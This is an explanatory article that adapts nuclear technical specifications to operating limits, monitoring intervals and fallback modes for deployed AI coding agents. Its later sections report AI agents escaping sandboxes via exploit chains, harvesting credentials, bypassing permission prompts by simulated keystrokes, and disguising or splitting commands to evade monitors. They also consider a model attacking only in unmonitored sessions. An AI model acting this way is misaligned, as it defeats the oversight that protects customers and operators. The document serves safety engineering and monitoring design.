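# Operating limits and fallback conditions for deployed frontier AI systems

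## What an operating limit is and where the format comes from

An operating limit is a condition that must hold for a deployed system to keep running in its current mode. Nuclear power plants run under documents that list such conditions. For each condition, the document specifies how often staff must check it, how long they have to correct a breach, and which safer mode the plant must enter if they miss that deadline. The operator of a frontier AI system (one built on the most capable models of its time) could write a similar document for its service.

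Operating limits are useful because a deployed AI service can change after its model is tested. A pre-release test describes the model with a particular set of tools and protective measures on the day of the test. The service then runs for months, during which a program that screens the model's outputs can crash without anyone noticing, an engineer can widen what the model may do on a customer's computers, and the developer can replace the model overnight. The test result may then no longer describe the service well. Testing more often reduces this problem, but someone still has to decide what the service may do while a protective measure is broken and being repaired.

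### The nuclear rule

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors, and each licence includes a document called the "technical specifications". A section of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36), lists what the document must contain. The rule dates from December 1968.

A safety limit is a bound on an important physical variable, such as pressure, that protects a barrier against the release of radioactivity. If a plant crosses one, the operator must shut the reactor down, notify the NRC, review the cause and keep the reactor off until the NRC authorises a restart. For example, the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors limit coolant pressure to 2,735 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The figure is in brackets because each plant fills in its own. If pressure exceeds the limit while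 the reactor is at power, the operator has one hour to bring it back within the limit and stop the chain reaction.

The next category is the "limiting safety system setting", or trip setting, which is the value at which automatic protection acts. Engineers must choose it so that the automatic action corrects the problem before the variable reaches the safety limit.

The limiting conditions for operation, or LCOs, come next and make up most of the document. An LCO is the lowest level of function or performance at which the plant may run. When a plant falls short of one, the operator must either shut down or follow a remedial action that the specifications permit, until the plant meets the condition again. The second option makes the format useful because equipment often breaks, and the LCO gives the operator a planned response and a deadline when it does.

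Under the Code of Federal Regulations, four kinds of item need an LCO:

- instruments that detect serious degradation of the boundary around the reactor coolant;
- variables, design features and restrictions that the accident analysis takes as its starting point;
- equipment that works to contain an accident once it has begun;
- anything else that operating experience or probabilistic risk assessment (a numerical estimate of how often chains of failures end in harm) has shown to be significant for public health and safety.

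Surveillance requirements are the tests, calibrations and inspections staff use to confirm that the plant meets its LCOs. Design features are characteristics, such as materials and geometry, that would significantly affect safety if altered and that no other category covers. Administrative controls deal with organisation, procedures, record-keeping, review and reporting.

These numbers must come from the plant's safety analysis report, in which the applicant works out what would happen in each accident that the plant has to withstand. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text, gives a simple example in which the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 psig and the specifications impose the same figure as a limit. The manual also describes the pool of water that condenses escaping steam when a boiling-water reactor loses its coolant. The accident analysis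 assumes that the pool starts at 110°F, which is cool enough to condense all the steam and keep the containment within its design pressure. The corresponding LCO keeps the pool from exceeding that temperature during normal operation. The limit therefore protects an assumption, and the finding that the containment survives depends on that assumption. If someone altered the plant so that the analysis no longer described it, operators could still meet the 110°F limit every day, but meeting it would give much less assurance that the containment would survive an accident.

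The rule also requires an applicant to submit a summary of the reasons for the specifications, called the "bases", which is not part of the binding text. If an old licence has no designated specifications, the whole safety analysis report counts as the specifications, although operators would find it hard to work from.

Each early plant had its own version. According to the NRC's manual, this produced great diversity in content and in how operators and inspectors read the requirements, so the NRC began a programme of standard texts in the 1970s and issued an improved set in April 1995. In the Code of Federal Regulations, the equivalent section for plants under the newer Part 53, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*, still keeps LCOs, surveillance requirements and the duty to shut down or follow a permitted remedial action. It also uses the phrase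 "operating limits", but for bounds whose breach could disable a required safety function. In the AI vocabulary below, an operating limit is the counterpart of an LCO.

### One entry: a diesel generator out of service

A nuclear plant's safety equipment normally runs on electricity from the grid, and emergency diesel generators take over if the grid fails. The NRC's *Clarification of the Term "Operable" as It Applies to Single Failure Criterion* (1980), a letter to all reactor operators, gives the typical requirement as two working diesel generators.

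Suppose one of them will not start. In simplified wording, the NRC's standard entry for Westinghouse plants runs like this:

| Condition | Required action | Completion time |
|---|---|---|
| One diesel generator out of service | Check that power from the grid is available | 1 hour, then once every 8 hours |
| | If equipment on the broken diesel has a backup that has also failed, declare that equipment out of service | 4 hours from discovery of the double fault |
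| | Establish that the other diesel does not share the fault, or test that it starts | 24 hours (plants may set their own figure) |
| | Repair the broken diesel | 72 hours |
| Any of these actions late | Bring the reactor to hot standby, then to hot shutdown | 6 hours, then 12 hours in total |

Only one of the four opening actions is a repair, and the other three check what the plant can still rely on. Staff check that the grid connection is sound because it can supply the plant with power. They also have a day to rule out a common cause of failure, because if bad fuel stopped the first diesel generator, the second may hold the same fuel.

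The operator has less time for repairs when less protection remains. If one diesel generator and one grid connection are out, the operator has 12 hours to restore either one. If both diesel generators are out, the operator has 2 hours to restore one. If three or more power sources are out, the entry allows no repair time and a default rule applies immediately.

The NRC's 1980 letter describes the permission to run a plant with a broken safety device as "a temporary relaxation of the single failure criterion", the principle that safety systems must still do their job if any one component fails. A plant with only one of its two diesels working doesn't meet this criterion, but the regulator accepts that for up to 72 hours so that the plant has a chance to repair the other without shutting down. The time limit is a judgement and varies. An amended licence page for the Cooper plant in the NRC's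 records, from around 2004, allows 7 days for the same repair. Some plants may also calculate a longer limit from a risk model.

In the standard specifications, the completion time runs from discovery, which normally means the moment when a senior licensed operator determines that the plant does not meet the LCO. If a diesel broke three weeks ago and nobody noticed, none of its 72 hours have been used. Surveillance requirements are there to find such failures. In the standard text, staff start each diesel every 31 days to check that it reaches the right voltage and frequency. A device counts as "operable" only if it can perform its safety function and the power, cooling, instruments and other support it needs to do so are also working, so a diesel in perfect order is still inoperable if it has no cooling water.

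### When no listed action applies

Nobody can list every combination of faults, so the specifications include a general rule, LCO 3.0.3, for the rest. It applies when an operator has neither met an LCO nor carried out the listed actions, when the document has no action for the situation, or when an entry directs the operator to it. The operator must begin shutting down within 1 hour and reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37, all counted from when the rule takes effect. The chain reaction cannot sustain itself in any of these modes, which differ in coolant temperature. In the standard Westinghouse text, the coolant is at least 350°F in hot standby and at most 200°F in cold shutdown. If a repair succeeds before the shutdown is complete, the operator may stop shutting down.

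The 37-hour limit allows a gradual shutdown rather than an immediate one. For a similar sequence in another entry, the NRC (2001) justified the times as long enough to step down "in an orderly manner and without challenging plant systems". According to the Technical Specifications Task Force, an industry group that drafts changes to the standard texts, the first hour lets operators prepare and coordinate the loss of output with whoever balances the electricity grid. Earlier versions were stricter. The model text of the 1980 letter required pressurised-water reactors to be in hot standby within that first hour.

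Plant operators have long argued that the rule still requires shutdown too soon. Mann (2021), in *Draft Traveler for NRC Feedback*, made their case for allowing a delay of up to 24 hours when the fault is unplanned and the plant assesses and manages the risk. Most of the equipment covered by the specifications is on standby, so its failure does not disturb a plant running at power, whereas a rapid shutdown does and also puts staff under time pressure during a procedure they seldom perform. A search of ten years of event reports, covering about 1,000 reactor-years, found 52 immediate shutdowns required by the specifications. Only about half of the shutdowns begun under LCO 3.0.3 were completed, which suggests that many of the faults could be fixed within hours.

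This argument comes from an industry that loses money whenever a reactor stops, so it deserves some skepticism. But Mann could also quote the NRC's own enforcement guidance, according to which full operation and cold shutdown are the two safest modes and moving between them can add risk. At a meeting in November 2024, NRC staff wanted a fuller justification for a revised proposal, which replaced the 1 hour with 6, and more explanation of how plants would determine the risk of running on for 24 hours (NRC meeting notes). The PWR Owners Group's *Licensing Committee 2022+ Product Catalog* (2025) lists a later revision among approved changes. The NRC's *Callaway Plant Unit 1, Application to Revise Technical Specifications to Adopt TSTF-585* (2026), released in May 2026, shows that at least one plant has asked to replace the older rule.

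### The same parts in an AI service

Specifications for an AI service would have to cover the whole service, as a plant's specifications cover the whole plant. They would apply to the deployed configuration, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the tools, the permissions, the software around the model, and the safeguards. A safeguard is anything outside the model's own dispositions that prevents or limits harm, such as a monitor, a classifier, a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), a permission rule or human review. The weights alone are too small a unit because the same weights can answer questions in a chat window or delete files on a company's servers, depending on the rest of the configuration.

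A hypothetical company offers a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software for customers. All figures in this example are assumptions. The service handles 10,000 sessions a day. In 1 session out of 50,000, the agent attempts a seriously harmful action, such as wiping a customer's live database. A monitor, a separate program that inspects the agent's actions before they take effect, stops 95% of these attempts when it is working. On average, the monitor fails silently once every 50 days, and sessions then continue with no harmful actions stopped and no alarm raised.

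Most parts of the nuclear document carry over to this service without much forcing. The right-hand column gives illustrations only.

| Nuclear specifications | AI counterpart | In the hypothetical coding-agent service |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Safety limit: the outer bound; crossing it requires a stop, and restart needs authorisation | A bound on seriously harmful actions that get past the monitor |
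| Limiting safety system setting | Trip setting: the value at which automatic protection acts, before the service reaches the safety limit | A number of stopped attempts at which the service suspends the agent |
| Limiting condition for operation | Operating limit: a condition that must hold for the service to keep running in its current mode | The monitor is working and covers every session |
| Surveillance frequency | Monitoring interval: the longest time allowed between two checks of an operating limit | The time between planted test attempts that the monitor ought to stop |
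| Required action | Required action: what the operator must do on finding a breach | Restore the monitor |
| Completion time | Completion time: the time allowed for that action, from discovery unless stated otherwise | The hours allowed for the repair |
| Lower mode, such as hot standby | Fallback mode: a more restricted way of running, for when the action is late | The agent proposes changes and a person runs them |
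| Design features | Fixed parts of the deployed configuration | The sandbox in which the agent works |
| Administrative controls | Roles, records and reporting | A named person who may authorise a restart |

The strict definition of "operable" also carries over. A monitor that correctly flags every harmful attempt but sends its flags to a mailbox nobody reads would not count as operable.

The counterpart of the safety analysis is harder to supply. For the coding agent, it would be a written argument that harm stays acceptably low, based on assumptions such as the monitor's 95% and the agent's 1 in 50,000. These assumptions correspond to the pool temperature of 110°F. Unlike a pool's temperature, a rate of harmful attempts can't be read from a gauge, and it applies only to a particular model in a particular configuration.

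Some further terms deal with change. An abrupt update is a change to the deployed configuration that takes effect immediately, before anyone has re-examined the operating limits. Change screening is a test of whether a change may proceed under the existing limits or needs new review. Nuclear plants have their own rules for this. Requalification means gathering evidence after a change that the operating limits still give the intended protection. The risk budget, which concerns repair time, is the largest added expected harm that the operator accepts for one period of degraded operation.

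Whether a safeguard is on standby or in constant use affects almost every number in such a document. An emergency diesel is on standby, so its absence matters only if the grid fails during the same 72 hours, which it usually doesn't. The coding agent's monitor is in use all day, and any harmful attempt made while it is down meets one fewer safeguard. An operator who copied the 72-hour limit from the diesel entry would be relying on a justification that doesn't apply to the monitor, because a monitor outage can lead to harm without a second, unlikely failure.

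## Which quantities to limit and where to set the thresholds

An operator setting limits for an AI service must first choose what to measure. The options fall into three categories: exposure, the condition of safeguards, and behaviour.

Exposure is how much harm the agent could do before anyone intervenes. It depends on which tools the agent can call, which permissions it has, how many agents run in parallel and how long each one runs unattended. The operator can read all of these from the service's settings and logs.

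Safeguard condition is how well the protective measures are working. Indicators include the share of sessions the monitor covers, the share of planted test attempts it stops, the delay between an alert and a response, and the number of flagged sessions waiting for human review.

Behaviour is what the model does with the access it has, such as how often it acts outside the scope the customer authorised.

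Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the newer US reactor rule, makes a loosely similar division. It requires limits on the inventory of radioactive material (how much could escape), and separate limits on how the plant runs and on the minimum performance of safety equipment.

Developers already publish a few such figures. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public documents to model a generic developer whose engineers work with a coding agent. It cites OpenAI's report that its monitor covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and Anthropic's report that its staff review roughly 30 session summaries a week. A team with a fixed reviewing capacity can fall behind quickly. If we further assume that the hypothetical coding-agent service flags 1 session in 1,000, reviewers would receive 70 sessions a week,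 and a team that read 30 would fall another 40 behind each week.

A simple formula connects the three kinds of quantity:

harmful actions per day = N × a × (1 − c × d)

N is the number of sessions a day, a is the share of sessions in which the agent attempts something seriously harmful, c is the share of sessions monitored, and d is the share of attempts the monitor stops. With the assumed figures and full coverage, 10,000 × 1/50,000 × 0.05 = 0.01 harmful actions a day, or one every 100 days while the monitor is working. Tools and permissions are not in the formula because they determine which harmful actions are possible; for example, an agent with read-only access can't wipe a database.

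Suppose the operator's safety argument holds for rates up to twice that, or one harmful action every 50 days. The rate would reach this limit if detection fell to 90%, coverage fell to about 94.7%, attempts rose to 1 session in 25,000, or the service grew to 20,000 sessions a day, with the other three quantities unchanged. If coverage and detection both fell to these values, a harmful action would get through about every 34 days. The operator therefore has to divide the allowed increase among the quantities before setting any threshold.

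### Which candidates earn a limit

Limiting everything an operator can measure caused problems at nuclear plants. After 1969, their specifications grew to include nearly every NRC requirement on reactor operation, partly because no clear criteria determined what belonged there. Every change needed the NRC's prior approval, and applications to amend licences increased several-fold. The NRC concluded in the Federal Register (1995) that this had drawn attention away from the more important requirements and had harmed safety to an extent it could not quantify. It therefore adopted the four criteria described in the previous section and let plants move everything else into documents they control themselves.

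To apply the criteria to the coding agent, we replace the accident analysis with the service's safety argument, and the physical barrier with the sandbox and permission rules, which keep the agent away from customers' live systems.

| Candidate | Closest nuclear criterion | Does it earn a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permissions | A starting assumption of the analysis | Yes |
| Number of parallel agents; length of unattended runs | A starting assumption of the analysis | Yes, if the safety argument relies on them |
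| Share of sessions monitored; detection rate on planted tests | Equipment that contains an accident | Yes |
| Alert delay; review backlog | Equipment that contains an accident | Only if a person must act to prevent the harm |
| Alarm for a breached sandbox | Instruments that detect a failing barrier | Yes |
| Rate of actions outside authorised scope | A starting assumption of the analysis | Yes by the wording, but it works better as a trip setting |

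Whether alert delay and review backlog need limits depends on how the service works. The hypothetical monitor blocks an action before it takes effect, so a long review queue does not let more harm through, and the operator could handle it through ordinary procedures. But according to Carlucci and colleagues, both OpenAI and Anthropic describe monitoring that happens after a session ends. With such monitoring, an alert may arrive after the agent's code has entered the product, so the delay needs a limit.

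The model's behaviour meets the criterion for starting assumptions because the safety argument relies on the figure of 1 attempt in 50,000 sessions. But it makes a poor operating limit, partly because it is slow to correct. An engineer can restart a failed monitor within hours, while changing what a model tends to do usually takes longer. The rate is also hard to measure. At 1 in 50,000, the service would see about six attempts in 30 days, and a count of six is statistically compatible with a true rate almost twice as high, which would use up the whole allowance. Milder breaches of scope are probably more frequent and so easier to count, but the operator would need evidence that they rise and fall with the serious ones. A sudden jump in attempts is much easier to detect and can be handled with a trip setting.

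The remaining nuclear criterion covers anything that operating experience or a numerical risk assessment has shown to matter. Experience with agents is beginning to supply candidates. Carlucci and colleagues list incidents that Anthropic documented with its Mythos Preview model. The model reached the internet through a chain of exploits, found credentials on the machine where it was running, and got past permission prompts by simulating keystrokes. An operator could reasonably respond by limiting which credentials exist anywhere inside the sandbox.

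The same researchers expect exceptions to permission rules to accumulate over months, but they inferred this from documents rather than observing it, so the evidence is too weak to meet the experience criterion. Exceptions should still be limited, because each one departs from the permissions assumed in the safety argument.

### Margin

A trip setting has to lie inside the safety limit because instrument readings contain errors and protection takes time to work. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (1996), a draft guide, reproduces a diagram of several levels between normal operation and the safety limit. The "analytical limit" is just inside the safety limit, and is the value at which the accident analysis assumes that protection will act. The trip setting is further in. The "allowable value" lies between the analytical limit and the trip setting, and is the furthest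 the trip setting may have drifted when staff test it. If it has drifted further, the instrument counts as out of service.

The gap between the safety limit and the analytical limit leaves room for the system to respond. ISA (2000), the engineering society behind the setpoint standard, explains that pressure can keep rising after an instrument detects it, and that the analysis has to show that even the most severe transient ends before the safety limit. The gap between the analytical limit and the trip setting allows for measurement error. Under the NRC's current guide, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), engineers must be 95% confident that their allowance covers 95% of an instrument's random error. If they have too little data, they must choose a bounding value and document the basis for it.

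Instruments also drift between calibrations. The guide gives the example of a transmitter that may drift by 0.25% of its range in six months but has to run for 24 months. The allowance should be 1% if the drift goes in the same direction in all four six-month periods, while the usual statistical method gives 0.5% if the periods are independent. The NRC issued its first guide on the subject in 1975, after many plants reported trip settings that had drifted out of bounds. Two decades later, it still found that plants didn't typically check their drift assumptions.

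The same reasoning applies to the coding agent's monitor. Suppose the safety argument requires a detection rate of at least 90%, and the operator measures the rate with planted attempts. With 100 attempts, the monitor must detect at least 96 before the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is 90% or better. A monitor that detects 95% of attempts, exactly as assumed, would fail that test more than half the time. With 500 attempts, the pass mark is 462, or 92.4%, and the same monitor would fail fewer than 1 test in 100. Larger tests let the operator set the threshold closer to the required rate while failing fewer monitors that meet it.

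Response delay matters more for the trip setting. Suppose the service automatically suspends the agent at the third stopped attempt in a day. At the assumed rates, chance alone would trigger a suspension about once in 1,000 days, compared with about once every two months at a setting of two.

Now suppose a malicious instruction spreads through a popular software library and attempts rise a hundredfold, to 20 a day. The monitor stops its third attempt after about four hours, by which time an average of 0.16 harmful actions have got past it. If the suspension has to wait six hours for an engineer, another 0.25 get through. Suspending at the first stopped attempt would prevent only about 0.1, so the operator would gain more by removing the wait than by lowering the threshold. Carlucci and colleagues identify the same problem, where a command to stop an agent comes too late because the decision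 procedure is slow or the warning is stuck in a queue.

The AI service also has less room for error than a reactor. A reactor can exceed its pressure limit without releasing any radioactivity. The coding agent's safety limit, however, counts harmful actions that have already got past the monitor, so customers may have lost data by the time the service reaches it.

### Policy Cards

*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a software-readable format for such thresholds. A Policy Card is a structured file that accompanies a deployed agent and lists what the agent may do, what it must pass to a person and what it must never do. The card also sets monitoring rules, performance targets and events that count as automatic failure. One worked example covers an assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care.

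| Part of the card | Medical-triage example |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Suggest an urgency category if vital signs are present, the risk score is below 0.6, confidence is at least 0.8 and there is no red-flag symptom |
| Passed to a person | Any red flag, confidence below 0.8, any missing vital sign, or chest pain in a patient aged 65 or over |
| Forbidden | Issuing a diagnosis or a prescription |
| Exception | An override for remote clinics, for up to 12 hours, with two-person approval and a callback reference |
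| Alarms | Among others, a bias measure that drifts by 0.1 or more, or an intake that takes over 300 seconds |
| Targets over 30 days | A median of 15 minutes until a clinician reviews the case; clinicians judge 90% of escalations warranted |
| Review | Every 14 days, under the clinical governance board |
| Automatic failure | A diagnosis or prescription issued, or triage without vital signs |

The card includes all three kinds of quantity. The ban on prescriptions limits exposure, the 15-minute target applies to a safeguard, and the automatic failures are events in the agent's behaviour. The 12-hour limit on the exception resembles a completion time because it caps how long the service may depart from its normal rules.

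The example has gaps as an operating document. Mavračić does not derive the 0.6 or the 0.8 from any analysis of harm, so an operator couldn't tell what protection would be lost by using 0.7 instead. The example also sets no time limit for repairing a broken alarm. The paper prints only four of the rules, and none of them covers a 40-year-old with a risk score of 0.7, high confidence, complete vital signs and no red flag. A full card would need a default for such cases, much as reactors have LCO 3.0.3.

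Policy Cards remain a proposal. The paper calls its examples validated, meaning that they pass an automated check of the file's structure and consistency, such as whether the log retention period is at least as long as the interval between reviews. The paper reports no live deployment and no measurement of whether an agent obeyed its card, and it disclaims fitness for safety-critical use.

Mavračić allows either a separate gateway or the agent itself to enforce the rules. Only the gateway is a safeguard in the sense used here, because when an agent reads its own card and applies the rules itself, compliance depends on the agent's dispositions.

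### Limits without a failure probability

The main objection to operating limits for AI is that no accepted method gives the probability that an AI component will fail. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), makes this point and adds that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance. The paper is about AI inside nuclear facilities and isn't formal guidance, but the difficulty is the same for a coding agent. The formula needs a failure probability to give an answer, and the 1 attempt in 50,000 sessions used here is an assumption.

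Newer work has not solved the problem. In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues rejected numerical risk estimates for loss of control, which they define as people no longer being able to check, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. Researchers have no agreed way to break such an event into steps, no past catastrophe from which to estimate a rate, and only immature tests of what models are inclined to do. Risk is easier to estimate for cyberattacks that people carry out with AI, because analysts have a standard list of attack steps and decades of data.

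An operator can still count the attempts that its monitor catches. But last month's count does not give the probability of an attempt next month if users bring different tasks, and it provides very little evidence about a kind of harm that has never happened.

An obvious option is to base limits on safeguards and exposure, which the operator can measure. The regulators' paper gives this some support, suggesting that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI component, such as conventional software that restricts its inputs and outputs to a safe range.

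For the coding agent, this reply works much better for exposure than for the monitor. If the operator assumes nothing about the model's behaviour and allows for a harmful attempt in every session, a monitor that stops 95% of attempts would let through 500 harmful actions a day. To reduce this to one every 50 days, the monitor would have to stop 99.9998% of attempts, and demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 1.5 million planted tests without a miss. A monitor only reduces the rate of harm by some factor, so its value still depends on how often the model attempts harm.

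A limit on permissions can prevent a harm however often the agent attempts it. For example, an agent can't wipe the live database if it has no credentials for it and cannot obtain any. The drawback is that some customers want an agent that can work on live systems. Even so, operators should rely mainly on limiting what the agent can access to prevent the worst harms, where they have the least evidence about its behaviour.

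The reply fails when a safeguard's performance depends on the model. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC acknowledge that developers who rely on other components to contain an AI must still understand certain aspects of it. Carlucci and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its monitor caught agents disguising commands in another encoding, splitting them into pieces and calling other copies of the same model to get around restrictions. A detection rate measured on crude planted attempts may be a poor predictor of how often a monitor catches attempts like these. Human review has a similar weakness because the reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation alongside its code, and may confirm the explanation without examining the code independently.

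Even near-complete monitoring coverage gives less protection if the model can tell when it is unobserved. At 99.9% coverage, the coding-agent service would leave 10 sessions a day unmonitored. This hardly changes the rate of harm if attempts are spread evenly across sessions, but if the agent makes all its attempts in those 10, every attempt succeeds and the rate is 20 times higher than under the original assumptions. Exposure limits also depend on the model, because a list of permissions describes only what the operator granted, and a more capable model may find a way out of the sandbox.

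Carlucci and colleagues derive a constraint that addresses this dependence. One hazard they identify is that safeguards don't match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy, which they invert into a requirement that safeguards match at all times. If the model exceeds what the safeguards were calibrated for, the developer must detect the mismatch and either upgrade the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can cover.

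The constraint gives the operator a clear choice of actions, but it nearly restates the hazard and does not explain how to detect the mismatch. Narrowing deployment also requires someone with the authority to do it. The published frameworks in the study included a named role that could expand deployment but none that could restrict it.

Suppose the operator has tested the coding agent's monitor only on sessions of up to one hour, and a more capable model can work unattended for eight. The operator has no data on detection in long sessions. Under the NRC's rule for missing data, it would use a documented bounding value for the detection rate, and only zero needs no further evidence. If the monitor caught nothing and every session were long, the service would let through a harmful action every five days, even if the new model attempted harm no more often than the old one. That is ten times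 the rate allowed in the safety argument, so the operator should keep the one-hour cap until it has tested the monitor on long sessions.

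## How often to check, and how long a fault can go unseen

A limit on a monitor's detection rate protects customers only if someone finds out when the monitor stops meeting it. In the hypothetical coding-agent service, whose figures are all assumptions, the agent attempts something seriously harmful about once every five days. Roughly one week in four would have no such attempts, so a week in which the monitor stops nothing is weak evidence that it works.

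The operator therefore needs to test the monitor from time to time with planted attempts, while the monitor checks the agent continuously. Boiling-water reactors combine continuous and periodic checks in a similar way. In an emergency, pressurised tanks called accumulators drive the control rods into the core. According to the NRC's training manual, instruments check the accumulators continuously, while staff measure the rods' insertion times only periodically. Staff can see a loss of pressure at once, but they don't find out that wear has slowed a rod until they next time it.

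For the coding agent, a simple program could confirm every minute that the monitor is running and has processed every session. This would find a crash quickly, but it would miss a monitor that still processes every session and no longer detects harm. Planting a harmful attempt to test whether the monitor flags it can reveal that fault.

Some checks run on a schedule, such as starting each emergency diesel generator every 31 days, and others follow an event. The NRC's standard specifications restrict a plant from entering a new operating mode until staff have completed the tests for that mode. The coding-agent operator could likewise test the monitor whenever it restarts, and whenever an engineer changes its software or the agent's permissions. If half of all silent failures began with a software release, a test right after each release would find those within minutes and leave the other half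 for the scheduled tests. A change of model needs a much larger test than a restart.

### The share of time a failure goes unseen

Suppose a safeguard fails silently at a rate of λ per day and the operator tests it every T days. Suppose also that each test finds any failure and that repair is immediate. If λT is small, the chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. The failure is equally likely to begin at any moment in the interval, so on average it lasts T/2 days before the next test. The expected downtime per interval is then λT × T/2, and dividing by the length of the interval gives the share of time for which the safeguard is down unnoticed:

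unseen downtime ≈ λT/2

The coding agent's monitor fails about once every 50 days, so its failure rate λ is 0.02 per day. The agent makes an average of 0.2 harmful attempts a day. A working monitor stops 0.19 of these, so an extra 0.19 attempts get through for each day the monitor is down.

| Test interval | Share of time down unnoticed | Extra harmful actions a year |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 7% | 4.9 |
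| Daily | 1% | 0.7 |
| Hourly | about 0.04% | 0.03 |

The approximation is slightly too high, and the error grows with the interval. The exact share is 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT), which is 6.7% for weekly tests. With the diesels' 31-day interval, the approximation would give 31% and the exact formula about 25%.

Weekly tests are too infrequent for this service. Even a working monitor lets through about 3.7 harmful actions a year, and the limit in the safety argument is twice that, or 7.3. Weekly testing brings the total to about 8.5. The longest interval that keeps the service within the limit is a little over five days, and only if detection, coverage, attempts and traffic all stay as assumed. Daily tests use up about a fifth of the margin between 3.7 and 7.3, which makes them a sensible starting point. Moving from daily to hourly tests prevents less than one more harmful action a year.

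The assumption of immediate repair matters more as tests become more frequent. If repairs take 12 hours on average, they add another 1% of downtime, as much as faults that go undetected between daily tests. If the operator switched to hourly tests without speeding up repairs, repairs would account for almost all the remaining downtime.

The formula also assumes that the test can find every failure. Suppose an hourly test finds nine in ten failures, and only a full inspection every 90 days finds the rest. Those remaining failures occur at a rate of 0.002 a day and leave the monitor down unnoticed about 9% of the time, which is worse than if a complete test were run once a week.

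### Late tests

Staff sometimes run a test late or forget it. For late tests, the NRC's standard specifications allow a grace period beyond the test interval when something unforeseen causes the delay. The NRC's manual adds that the grace period is not meant for operational convenience.

Suppose the coding-agent operator tests daily and allows a quarter more time, or six hours, when necessary. An occasional 30-hour gap would hardly affect unseen downtime. But if staff took the extra six hours every time, the real interval would be 30 hours, and by the formula unseen downtime would rise from 1% to 1.25%.

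If staff discover that they missed a test, another rule lets them delay declaring the equipment out of service. Later versions of the rule require them to assess and manage the risk during the delay. The delay is reasonable because a missed test is much weaker evidence of a fault than a failed one. Two days after its last successful test, the coding agent's monitor has about a 4% chance of having failed, but after two weeks the chance is 24%, and the operator can no longer presume that it works. According to the manual, this relief is not intended for a test that staff have never performed, since there is no earlier pass to rely on.

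The NRC also allows plants to set test intervals in a programme outside the specifications. An AI operator would need similar freedom, because its first estimate of the failure rate λ will be little better than a guess. If the monitor turns out to fail every 25 days instead of every 50, the operator must test twice as often to keep unseen downtime at the same level.

### False alarms and sequential tests

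Frequent tests produce false alarms. A working monitor that stops 95% of harmful attempts will miss about 1 in 20 of those planted as tests. If the operator plants one a day and treats every miss as a monitor failure, it will investigate a false alarm about every 20 days and a real failure about every 50. If it plants one an hour, it will get more than one false alarm a day, and staff would soon stop taking them seriously.

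An operator can easily detect a monitor that has stopped working completely, with few false alarms, by planting three attempts at a time and raising an alarm only if the monitor misses all three. A healthy monitor misses all three once in 8,000 tests, or about once in 11 months of hourly testing. This rate holds only if the three attempts are of different kinds, because a monitor that misses one trick will probably miss three copies of it.

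A partial decline is harder to find. If detection slips from 95% to 90%, the lowest rate the safety argument allows, the monitor still stops most planted attempts. If the operator runs a statistical test every week with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, a healthy monitor has a 93% chance of failing at least one test in a year.

Sequential tests solve this problem by letting the operator look at the results as often as it likes while keeping the total risk of a false alarm fixed. A simple version uses the running score from the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s:

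E = (p₁/p₀)^m × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))^(n − m)

Here n is the number of planted attempts so far, m is the number missed, p₀ is the miss rate of a healthy monitor (5%), and p₁ is the miss rate the operator wants to detect (10%). The score starts at 1. Each miss doubles it, and each catch multiplies it by about 0.947. The operator raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

While the monitor is healthy, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because the expected multiplier at each step is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 1. A gambler who starts with 1 unit in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%, even if the operator checks the score after every attempt for years. If detection is only 90% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 160 planted attempts on average, or just under a week at one an hour.

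The simple version is slow to detect a monitor that fails after months of working, because the score shrinks towards zero while the monitor is working. A monitor that failed completely after three months of hourly attempts would typically miss more than 50 in a row before the alarm went off. The usual correction is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. This changes the guarantee from a fixed total risk of a false alarm to a minimum average gap between false alarms. That minimum, counted in planted attempts, equals the alarm threshold. With a threshold of 10,000 and one attempt an hour, false alarms would come at least 13 months apart on average. The operator would learn of a complete failure within 14 hours and of a decline to 90% in two to three weeks.

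A developer that checks a model's behaviour at every step faces the same problem on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor whose first stage inspects the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. If each of these checks could alert a person, even a tiny error rate would produce more false alarms than staff could handle. The first stage instead passes what it flags to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions.

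### Coverage and delay in practice

Most public figures on monitoring concern the coding agents that developers use internally. *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, Help Net Security's account of the study by Carlucci and colleagues, reports that a frontier reasoning model reviews 99.9% of these agents' traffic at OpenAI, with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, people read roughly thirty summaries each week at the end of a layered pipeline.

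The human layer depends almost entirely on the earlier, automated layers to choose the thirty summaries well. If the coding-agent service had the same reading capacity and picked sessions at random, a reader would see a harmful attempt about once in 32 years. If the first filter failed silently, summaries could keep arriving each week with no sign of a problem.

Pressure to reduce the load can also weaken the filters. Carlucci and colleagues expect developers to remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything real. A rule against a very rare harm may go years without a catch even if it works perfectly, so a lack of catches is a poor reason to remove it. Planting test attempts would show whether the rule still works.

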